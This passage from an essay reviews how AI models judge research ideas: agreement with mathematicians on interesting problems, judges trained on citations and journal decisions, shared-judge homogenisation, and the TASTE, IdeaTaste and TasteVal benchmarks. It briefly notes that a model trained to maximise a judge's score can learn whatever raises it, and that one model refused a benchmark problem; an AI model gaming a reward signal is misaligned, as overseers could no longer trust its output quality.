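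The models broadly agreed with people about which problems were more interesting. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and the human averages, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. The same measure between two random halves of the human participants was about 0.72. However, Mishra and colleagues used only 18 problems, one of which, "What is 28 + 13?", was meant to catch careless participants. Including such an obviously dull problem could make the agreement look stronger.

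The models were worse at reproducing the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, a model's ratings of a problem would have to move to match the spread of human ratings. The distance was 12 to 22 points, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, came closest. Combining it with three others reduced the distance to 9.1, so a group of different models can represent a range of tastes better than one model.

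Most of the models' interest ratings also closely tracked their difficulty ratings. The squared correlation between the two was usually above 0.8, compared with 0.47 for the average participant. A system that used such a model to rank problems by interest would mostly choose hard ones.

Mishra and colleagues also surveyed 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about why problems interested them. The three reasons they chose most often were a simple and elegant statement, a solution that needs no sophisticated techniques, and an elegant solution. The competitors used the whole scale, from "not important" to "very important", when they rated the general importance of each reason. Most models gave only one or two different answers per reason, even when asked 50 times. Only two Mistral models came close to the human pattern.

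Thirty other participants, who didn't know where the problems came from, rated problems that three language models had generated. The models that had best matched human taste on problems written by people were no better than the rest at predicting these ratings. The study is small, but it suggests that a model tested on human work may be a less reliable judge of its own ideas.

### Beauty and simplicity in proofs

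The Olympiad survey combined "simple and elegant" in a single answer, and mathematicians often pair the two. But Inglis and Aberdein's survey, which O'Loughlin and McCallum used against McAllister, found them unrelated. Mathematicians' descriptions of proofs varied along four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Simplicity is the opposite of intricacy, so it belongs to a different dimension from beauty.

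A machine that ranks proofs by length would therefore not rank them by beauty as mathematicians see it. Gangloff's shared weights don't establish what beauty is, because people also mark and name theorems for other reasons. But both studies are evidence against the usual shortcut of programming a taste for elegance as a penalty on complexity.

### Interesting theorems and true conjectures

A proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, but not whether it is interesting. A true theorem can be dull, and the beautiful conjectures about fast multiplication were interesting even though they were false.

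Gangloff tested this difference with close variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out. A language model wrote special cases, weaker versions, generalisations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems, and Gangloff kept those that an automated prover could prove. A typical group contained the real theorem and about five variants. Lean would accept all of them, so it can't distinguish the real theorem from the variants. The language-model judge ranked the real theorem first in 34% of the groups and the features did so in 33%, compared with 21% for a random choice.

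The features did much better, at 55%, when Gangloff included how predictable each statement was from the text before it in the file. But the people who wrote that text already knew which theorem they were leading up to, a hint that a system exploring new mathematics does not have.

A system can learn from Lean alone whether its proofs are valid, but feedback on whether its theorems are interesting comes mostly from choices that people make later, sometimes for reasons other than interest. For example, people may name a result after its author because the author is famous, or include it in a curriculum because it is easy to teach.

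New definitions are harder still to judge in advance. The features predicted which definitions Mathlib's contributors would mark as important with an accuracy of only 0.609, and the judge's accuracy was 0.549. Later use predicted this better, at 0.677. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system could keep a new definition provisionally and see what it helps to state and prove. This would give the system some feedback of its own, but it would still have to decide which of the resulting theorems were worth having.

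## Models trained on citations and journal decisions

Mathematicians have singled out only a few thousand theorems. Citations and journal decisions are a much larger record of what scientists value. Developers can train a model on that record to rank new ideas, then use the rankings to train a second model to produce ideas that rank well. The first model will favour whatever scientists have rewarded, whether elegance or fashion, and its score doesn't distinguish between them.

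### A judge trained on citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong and colleagues describe a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, where the feedback is citation counts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from a large public archive of preprints, 83% of them in physics. They paired papers from the same subfield that appeared at about the same time, because fields differ in how much they cite and older papers have had longer to collect citations. One paper in each pair must have at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap must be at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 40 citations can therefore be paired with one that has 25 but not with one that has 33.

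The training then has three steps:

1. A model called the judge receives two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and names the paper it expects to have more citations. It scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
2. A second model, the thinker, receives a recent, highly cited paper and proposes eight ideas for follow-up research. The judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament.
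3. Each idea's reward is its win rate, and training makes ideas with above-average rewards more likely.

If the thinker proposes G ideas and idea i wins wᵢ of its comparisons, the reward is

rᵢ = wᵢ / (G − 1)

An invented example has four ideas and therefore six pairwise comparisons. A beats the other three, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B.

| Idea | Beats | Win rate | Compared with the average |
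|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C and D | 3/3 = 1 | +0.50 |
| B | C | 1/3 | −0.17 |
| C | D | 1/3 | −0.17 |
| D | B | 1/3 | −0.17 |

The average is always 1/2, because every comparison has one winner. The method therefore works even when the judge's preferences run in a circle, as they do for B, C and D. But the reward is only relative, so A earns the full reward even if all four ideas are worthless.

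Tong and colleagues tested the judge by showing it each pair of papers in both orders, and counted an answer as right only if it was right both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always named the first paper would score zero. A judge with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training. On papers from 2025, newer than any in the training pairs, the judge scored 83.1%.

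Training thus brought a fairly small model level with a leading general one, which had apparently learned much the same sense of what scientists cite from general training text. The test pairs were also easier than the training pairs, and easier than a laboratory's choice between two good proposals, because the more-cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count.

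Three general models compared the thinker's ideas with those of the same model before training, and voted on which would attract more citations. The trained thinker won 81.5% of these comparisons. But a thinker trained with an untrained model as its judge won 73.0%, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the proposed research.

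### A judge trained on journal decisions

Citations build up over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the author's contacts, so Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained models on journal decisions instead. They worked in eight fields and studied management research most closely. Experts on the team sorted 19 management journals into four tiers. The team then reduced articles to short pitches that gave the research question and the theory but no methods, results or names. They trained models on 4,479 pitches labelled with the journal's tier and tested them on 120 newer pitches, 30 from each tier.

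| Who judged the pitches | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven leading general models from March 2026, on average | 31.1% |
| The best of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journal decisions | 59.2% |

The majority votes leave out ties, and the editors tied on 31 of the 120 pitches. Only about three editors rated each pitch.

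The trained model was clearly better than the editors at guessing the tier of the journal where a pitch had ended up. This doesn't show that the model was better at recognising good ideas, because guesses were scored only against the journal's tier. An editor who rightly thought that a top journal had published a weak idea would lose a point. The journals' own editors had also read whole papers, with methods and results, before they decided.

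The general models scored low partly because of where they drew the lines between tiers. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked which of two pitches came from the higher tier, three leading general models were right 74% to 79% of the time, and a model trained on journal decisions was right 84.3% of the time. General models were therefore reasonably good at telling which pitch was better by the journals' standard, but not at telling how good each one was.

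These models may be weakest at judging importance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) gave a language model 41 accounting papers to score. The model's ratings of correctness predicted which papers the top three accounting journals would publish, but its ratings of originality and significance didn't. GPT-5's ratings followed the same pattern.

Journal decisions have their own biases. Li (2026), in *Merit or networks?*, used a model of the same kind to score the ideas in 6,208 economics working papers, then checked where they were published. Among papers with ideas that the model rated only "fair", 1.9% of those by authors without professional connections reached one of the five most prestigious journals, compared with 14.1% of those by highly connected authors. The model may have missed qualities that explain some of the gap, but the same pattern appeared when Li used scores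 from a general model that had not been trained on journal decisions. In the natural sciences, researchers at the University of Vermont and the University of Colorado examined submissions to top journals and found slightly higher acceptance rates for Western scientists, larger teams and highly ranked universities.

Li also found that how well a study was carried out and written up predicted citations about five times as strongly as the idea score did, while the idea score was more useful for predicting which papers reached the top journals. A model trained on citations would therefore acquire a somewhat different taste from one trained on journal decisions, though developers might call both "scientific taste".

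Such a taste also becomes outdated. A model that Gong and colleagues trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new pitches, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The older model rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional because the journals had become more selective. McAllister's theory predicts this delay for any taste learned from a past record. Here retraining corrects it, since journals publish new decisions every month.

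### One researcher's taste

Both methods average over thousands of scientists, whereas *TIGER* models what a single researcher likes. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 machine-written ideas responding to 400 real requests for research topics. For each of the five raters, the TIGER team trained a reward model to predict the ratings, then used that reward model to train a small model to write new ideas.

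Each researcher then chose between ideas from their own tailored model and ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, without knowing which was which. One preferred the tailored model in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. The results are encouraging for such a small model, but they could be luck. Someone with no preference would have about a 10% chance of picking the tailored model at least 19 times out of 30, and about a 29% chance of picking it at least 17 times.

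A model that judges ideas by one scientist's taste has an advantage over one that uses the community's taste when that scientist is deciding what to pursue, because they will spend years on the idea. But its judgment is no better as evidence that a theory is true. It would have given a physicist in Dirac's position a steady supply of beautiful equations, whether or not they were true.

### From cited to good, and from good to true

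A high score from a model trained on citations is evidence that scientists will cite an idea. We can conclude that the idea is good only if we also assume that scientists mostly cite good ideas, and we need a further assumption to conclude that it is true.

Errors in predicting citations add to the errors in using citations to measure quality. Suppose that the judge picks the more cited of two papers 83% of the time, and that the more cited paper is the better one 70% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the judge picks the better paper about 63% of the time (0.83 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.30). The 70% is invented, because nobody has an independent measure of quality for hundreds of thousands of papers. Scientists cite papers because they are good, but also because they contain a useful dataset, summarise a field, or make a mistake that needs correcting.

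The loss is probably greater when a second model is trained to maximise the judge's score, since it can learn whatever raises that score. TIGER offers some evidence. Its full reward combines a taste score with penalties for ideas that are unfaithful to earlier work, unoriginal, impractical, unimportant or incoherent. The team also trained a version on the taste score alone. That score came from a reward model trained on a language model's ratings, yet the same language model preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 pairs.

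A thought experiment helps to separate scientists' approval of a theory from its truth. Suppose that in 2000 somebody had trained a judge on particle-physics citations from the 1990s, then asked it to compare a new supersymmetric model, which explains why the Higgs boson is light, with a new ad hoc model that has no such motivation. The judge would pick the supersymmetric model, because physicists had cited work on supersymmetry heavily. If its developers then checked its choices against papers from the next few years, much as Tong and colleagues did with papers from 2025, it would do very well, because physicists went on citing supersymmetry.

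The Large Hadron Collider found no superpartners in the 2010s, but if a model trained on citations had favored supersymmetry, its record would barely suffer. Physicists who look for superpartners without success still cite the theory they were testing, so each failed search adds to its citation count, and that count doesn't fall when a paper loses credibility.

The hypothetical model would sometimes be right. It might well have favoured work on neutrino masses, which physicists also cited heavily and which experiments confirmed. A high score for supersymmetry would also have been reasonable as a guide to what to research, since the theory was worth testing. But a physicist couldn't tell from the two high scores that only one of the subjects described nature.

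Tong and colleagues have a reply to such doubts. They define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can expect over all future years, and they regard this total as the community's long-run verdict, not a passing fashion. They cite David Hume, who argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good critics. They have a point, because individual experts are unreliable (the management editors barely agreed on which tier a pitch belonged to), and the choices many scientists make about what to build on can average out individual quirks. If an idea helps other people's research, that is also a reason to work on it, whether or not it turns out to be true.

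They also checked whether the judge had merely learned to recognise famous laboratories or popular topics. They tested it on pairs of papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter of the year, and on pairs about closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The judge also predicted measures it hadn't trained on, scoring 86.3% on online attention and 88.5% on which of two machine-learning papers conference reviewers had rated higher. The reviewer test, however, only used papers from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths.

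These controls are good evidence that the judge has learned more than fame. They don't help with the thought experiment, because citations, reviewers' ratings and online attention are all kinds of approval, and a mistaken preference shared by all physicists will show up in all three. The test on new papers also doesn't measure long-term influence. Tong and colleagues took the citation counts for the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for about a year and a half. They accept that some papers start slowly and become influential later, and that their method doesn't yet allow for this.

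### Why Kuhn wanted scientists to disagree

Even a model with good taste could do harm if everyone followed it. Thomas Kuhn gave the classic reason in a 1973 lecture. He listed five criteria that scientists share when they compare theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The criteria don't dictate a choice, because scientists interpret and weigh them differently. Critics had complained that this made science subjective. Kuhn answered that science needs the disagreement, because it spreads the risk. A new theory usually starts with few results, so somebody has to work on it before it is clearly better than the old one. Most new theories fail, so somebody also has to keep improving the old one. If all scientists applied the same rule, they would all switch to the new theory at once or all stay with the old one.

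An invented example makes this concrete. An established theory scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for simplicity. A newcomer scores 6 and 8. A scientist who gives accuracy a weight of w, and simplicity the rest, rates the theories like this:

established theory: 8w + 5(1 − w) = 5 + 3w

newcomer: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

The two are equal when w is 0.6. If scientists' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 60% of them work on the newcomer and 40% stay with the established theory. If they all consult one judge whose weight is 0.59, everyone works on the newcomer. If its developers then retrain it and the weight moves to 0.61, everyone switches to the established theory. Neither weight is unreasonable, but each leaves one theory with nobody working on it.

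*The Beauty Everywhere* (2022) applies a similar argument to AI. It says scientific progress depends on scientists judging theories differently, which they can do because they use several criteria. It concludes that developers should build in aesthetic criteria such as simplicity and fertility instead of concentrating on accuracy. But the example above already has two criteria, one of them aesthetic, and the whole field still moves together. The benefit Kuhn described comes from scientists weighting criteria differently, and a single judge has only one set of weights, however many criteria it uses.

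Kuhn's argument is weaker once the evidence clearly favours one theory, because spreading effort across rivals is then wasteful. Scientists who trained in the same departments may also weigh the criteria alike, as particle physicists did with naturalness, so in some fields using one shared model to judge theories would remove less diversity than Kuhn supposed.

### Is research already narrowing?

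Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of AI's effect on the range of research, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025, and identified about 311,000 that used AI. They placed each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics are close together, and measured how much of the space a sample of papers covered. Samples of papers that used AI covered 4.63% less of the space than samples of papers that didn't. Papers that built on the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that many people were working on similar topics without engaging with each other's work.

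Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Ambitious scientists may have been more likely to take up AI, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

The study provides little evidence about AI as a judge of ideas, because most of the papers predate language models and the AI in them mainly analysed data. Hao and colleagues found that AI use clusters where data are plentiful, so most of the narrowing is probably due to a scarcity of data in other areas rather than a machine's taste. But they also found that papers that use AI receive nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers, so a judge trained on citations could learn to prefer them and send more scientists towards the same data-rich topics. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

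Two studies from late 2026 on scientific writing since language models became common appear to disagree. In *More of the same?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) compared papers in eight fields with a fixed number of papers from the previous five years. The average share of a paper's text that closely resembled a recent paper rose from about 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one such passage. Pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point were more than five times as common in 2025 as in an average year before 2021.

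In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used 2.5 million full texts to measure how much the vocabulary of randomly chosen papers overlaps. The variety of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed between 2015 and 2025. In computer science it has fallen since 2015, though slightly more slowly since 2021. Biology and medicine seemed to narrow sharply after 2022, but most of that decline disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

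Both findings can be right. Doron-Arad and Mossel looked for close matches between papers on the same subject, whereas two papers picked at random from all of physics have little in common whatever their authors do. Scientists could be spread over as many topics as before but write more similar papers about each. Language models are a plausible cause of the growing similarity, but the growth began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they can't be the only cause. The evidence so far doesn't establish that AI has narrowed the range of questions scientists ask. It also comes from a time when people still chose nearly all the questions, so we can't tell from it what would happen if machines chose them.

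### Many systems with one judge

Using several judges from different companies may not be much of a safeguard, because judges that learned from the same record may not differ enough. Gong and colleagues trained four models of different sizes and makes on the same management decisions, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Pairs of models scored between 0.50 and 0.60, while the human panels scored between 0.03 and 0.05. The two measures aren't identical, and much of the human disagreement is surely noise. But replacing a human panel with these models would remove the fruitful disagreement that Kuhn had in mind along with the noise.

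*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes recent evidence that the outputs of different families of general models are also converging on a narrow set of ideas. TIGER's results are more specific and show how well a reward model trained on one rater's scores predicted another rater's preferences. The figures are the percentages of idea pairs that the reward model put in the right order.

| Reward model trained on ratings by | Predicting Gemini 3.7 Flash | Predicting researcher 1 | Predicting researcher 2 |
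|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91 | 54 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92 | 60 | 53 |
| Researcher 1 | 71 | 77 | 75 |
| Researcher 2 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

A model of Claude's taste predicted Gemini's preferences almost as well as a model of Gemini's own taste did, even though the two systems come from rival companies. It predicted the second researcher's preferences slightly worse than chance. A model of either researcher's taste predicted the other's preferences fairly well. The study included only two researchers, so these results may reflect their particular tastes more than those of scientists in general. The reward models for Claude and Gemini also received a summary of earlier research that the researchers' models did not. Still, a laboratory that asked both Claude and Gemini for a second opinion would have received much the same opinion from each.

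Sharing a model matters most when laboratories use it to select only its top-ranked ideas. Suppose 100 laboratories can each test 10 ideas from a common list of 1,000. If each laboratory picks at random, they will test about 634 different ideas in total, but if they all use the same model's top 10, they will test only those 10. Some repetition is useful because a single experiment can mislead, but testing each idea 100 times is too much.

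The same judge could also produce the widest coverage if somebody used it to divide the 1,000 ideas among the 100 laboratories instead of giving every laboratory the same top 10. Together, the laboratories could test every idea once, or test promising ones several times and the rest less often. That would take coordination, which competing laboratories and companies seldom manage. More simply, each laboratory could pick ideas at random, with higher-scoring ideas more likely to be picked but low-scoring ones still having a chance.

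Gong and colleagues suggest letting their models fast-track or reject the pitches they are most confident about and sending the uncertain ones to human reviewers. The models' confidence was a good guide to their accuracy. For the tenth of pitches they were most confident about, the models identified the right tier about 95% of the time, averaged over the eight fields. Dividing the work this way would save a lot of reviewing and would work well if the aim were to reproduce the journals' decisions. But the team warns that models trained on journal decisions may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant ideas. If a model confidently placed an unusual idea in the bottom tier, the idea would never reach a person who might disagree.

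Once laboratories use a model trained on citations to help choose their projects, the ideas it ranks highly would get the experiments, papers and citations, and its successor would be trained on those citations. Nobody would learn how the low-ranked ideas would have turned out unless somebody tested a sample of them, just as a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

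## Research taste scored by agreement and by results

Developers can score a machine's taste by how often its choices agree with those of scientists, or by how well the chosen research turns out. Judges trained on citations are usually scored by agreement. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 show how much the choice of scoring method matters. TASTE and IdeaTaste measure agreement, and TasteVal measures results. All three cover AI and computing research, and they test research taste in general, of which a sense of elegance is only one part.

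### Predicting what safety researchers prefer

Much AI safety research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so researchers can't check many proposals against results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore measures how well models predict which of two proposals an experienced safety researcher prefers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5 and reported their confidence. Each proposal had four scorers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of someone in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

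| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before discussion, experts agreed only slightly more often than chance. Discussion raised agreement only among strongly confident researchers, who gave only 65 of the 353 preferences recorded afterwards.

Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, including pairs from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well another expert would predict the first researcher's preference, they drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. These scores matched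 the preference 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, which requires a single other researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

The filters make the preferences more reliable but remove most of the close calls, where a laboratory most needs good taste. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences and another supplied 27, so a high score partly reflects agreement with those two people. The benchmark also contains few unusual ideas. When the team chose among Opus 4.6's proposals, it favoured those most similar to proposals by full-time researchers. The team thought this improved quality but reduced novelty.

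The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, so it matched the researchers on only about a quarter of the remaining 18. Models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although they were instructed to judge the ideas on their merits. Hiding the question raised their agreement with the researchers on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so some of the disagreement came from reading the task too literally.

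Agreement can also rise for reasons unrelated to judgment. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often just noted which techniques a particular researcher liked.

### Proposals compared with the following year's papers

*IdeaTaste* compares models with a whole research community. Six models, most small or inexpensive, searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote proposals in groups of 300. The benchmark measures how closely each group resembles the papers that researchers in the same area published between January and August 2026.

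It makes this comparison for reading, using the overlap between lists of cited papers, and for ideas. To compare ideas, a language model splits each document into five parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and labels which parts match. Rarer matches count for more. If a fraction p of the 2026 papers share a part with a similar 2026 paper, that part has a weight of log₂(1/p). In machine learning systems, 28% of papers shared a problem and 4% shared an approach, so the weights are about 1.8 and 4.6.

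The 2026 papers also set the human level, which is how well they match one another. The models reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas, and groups up to 17 times larger didn't come close to it either. Most of the models cited a wider range of work than the human researchers did. The models took up many of the same problems as the researchers but rarely used the same approach. In one example, researchers adapted a model of a changing environment by training small additions to it, while a machine proposal left the model unchanged and gave it a store of past observations to consult.

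*IdeaTaste* concludes that proposals resembling no published paper were weaker ideas rather than opportunities that everyone had missed. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. On a 100-point scale of expected success, proposals with a human counterpart scored 15 points below their matching papers, while proposals without one scored 26 points below the unmatched papers.

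That is probably true on average, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody carried out the proposals, so "expected success" is another expert opinion. The papers also had an advantage, because researchers could drop failed ideas before publishing. And reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers came from a machine, and these guesses may have affected their scores.

The review also gives a reason not to treat resemblance to human ideas as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, but it received the highest rating, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Reviewers saw only about 16 proposals from each model, so the exact ranking isn't reliable.

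### Choosing experiments that work

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored research taste by results instead. They gave models and human experts the same eight problems, in areas such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a chip for training AI models, and the final score came from test data hidden from both the models and the experts.

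The model under test describes an experiment, reads a report of what happened and decides what to try next. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs all the code, so that a model with poor ideas can't beat one with good ideas by programming faster. The agent isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a machine. The split doesn't seem to have distorted the scores much, since Opus 4.8 performed about equally well when it did both jobs.

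Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. They define a model's efficiency by the computing time that each side needs to reach the same score:

efficiency = expert's hours / model's hours

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 hours and the model passes 1.0 after 20 hours, the model's efficiency is 40/20 = 2. If the model instead finishes with 0.6 after 40 hours and the expert passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the model's efficiency is 10/40 = 0.25.

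Each model made six attempts per problem. Jaffe and Sherburn combined the results with a geometric mean, so a model that is four times as efficient as the expert on one problem and a quarter as efficient on another averages 1. They measured the newest models against Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result to the human scale, because a direct comparison with the expert does not count any progress beyond the expert's final score.

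Claude Opus 5.5 had an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one problem, so its score covers seven, but scoring everyone on only those seven lowers the figure only slightly, to 2.25. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

This is good evidence that a machine can choose experiments well when it has a fixed problem and a clear measure of progress. Real research often has no such measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had made their attempts with the score visible.

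Success also didn't require much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most combined known methods.

The models didn't always work as the experts did. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, yet its estimated efficiency was 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81. Repeating experiments is still a sound habit, and Fable 5.1 might have done better if it had done so more often.

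### When agreement and success come apart

The scores of 60% and 2.3 come from different models working on different tasks, so they don't show that AI models have worse taste than experts by one measure and better taste by the other. Opus 5 took both tests, and it performed near chance on TASTE while roughly matching the best experts on four of TasteVal's problems. Even that comparison is imprecise, because TASTE requires a verdict before anyone has run an experiment, whereas TasteVal lets a model learn from each result before it chooses again. A model with poor first guesses can therefore still do well on TasteVal.

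A model's rate of agreement with experts doesn't show whether it is much worse than they are at judging proposals or much better. Suppose that experts pick the better of two proposals in 70 out of 100 pairs, and that a model agrees with them on 60 pairs. If the experts are right on all 40 pairs where they and the model disagree, the model is right on only 30 pairs. If the experts are instead right on all 60 pairs where the two agree and on only 10 of the others, the model is right on 90.

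The range narrows if we assume that researchers in TASTE are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Then 77% agreement between them means that each picks the better proposal about 87% of the time. A model that also errs independently and agrees with them 60% of the time is right about 64% of the time, so on these assumptions Fable 5 has worse taste than the researchers. But people who trained together and read the same papers may make the same mistakes, in which case the 87% estimate is too high.

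The table shows what each combination of agreement and success would mean for inherited taste.

| Agreement with experts | Success of the machine's choices | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The experts' taste works in this field, so inheriting it is reasonable while conditions stay similar |
| High | Low | The machine has probably copied a fault in the experts' taste |
| Low | High | The machine's taste is useful, and training it to agree with experts could spoil it |
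| Low | Low | The machine should inherit the experts' taste if their choices succeed more often |

A judge that learned from 1990s citations to favour supersymmetry would belong in the second row, but a laboratory that measured only agreement would put it in the first.

Placing a real system in the table would require measuring agreement and success on the same choices. For example, experts and a model could separately rank a set of proposed experiments, and a laboratory could then run them all. None of the three benchmarks does this. The experiments on which the rankings differ most would be the most informative, because their results would show whether disagreeing with experts is a mistake or an advantage.

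### Research without a quick score

TasteVal's problems are unusual because scoring an attempt typically takes less than ten minutes. In particle physics, results can take decades. In AI research, the largest training runs cost too much to repeat just to compare two researchers' judgment. Some questions are conceptual, such as whether an argument about the risks of future AI systems is sound, so no experiment available now would settle them.

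Choosing the problem is particularly hard to score. TasteVal supplies the problems, so its results don't show whether a model would have picked good ones. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, tested this in political economy and found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* measured how closely models resembled human researchers, and found them closer on problems than on approaches. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hall and Myers, because a model can choose a familiar problem that isn't a good one, or design a good study that nobody else has thought of.

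Agreement with experts may be the only measure available for such work, but developers can sometimes break a judgment into parts and test some of them. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Experiments could settle some of these, but not the 21% that came from valuing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Another 17% arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

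A laboratory can score one part of a model's research taste, its ability to forecast experimental results. A researcher who forecasts well can skip experiments with predictable results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from crudely guessing that the next score will equal the last and the smallest error that random variation allows.

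### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Slow fields already have results for choices scientists made long ago. Developers could give those choices to a model trained only on what scientists knew at the time and score its answers immediately.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis intends it as a test of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes several similar attempts, none of which has come close to passing.

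In *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, independent researcher Michael Hla describes training Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. Most of its answers failed, and it often seemed to imitate the phrasing of old physics books. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which supplies part of the insight the test is meant to look for.

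*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931. It learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). That is still far less text than leading models learn from, so a failure by either model may only show that it was too small.

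A success might not be convincing either, because later knowledge can leak in. Levine and colleagues call such models free of contamination "by construction", but 张 reports that theirs could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Old documents may carry the wrong date, and digitisation can mix in newer text. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

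*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks whether later text leaked into a model's training with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models trained on old text generally kept to their cutoffs, but a low score on later events doesn't prove that a model is clean, because a weak model may fail to recall even events it has read about.

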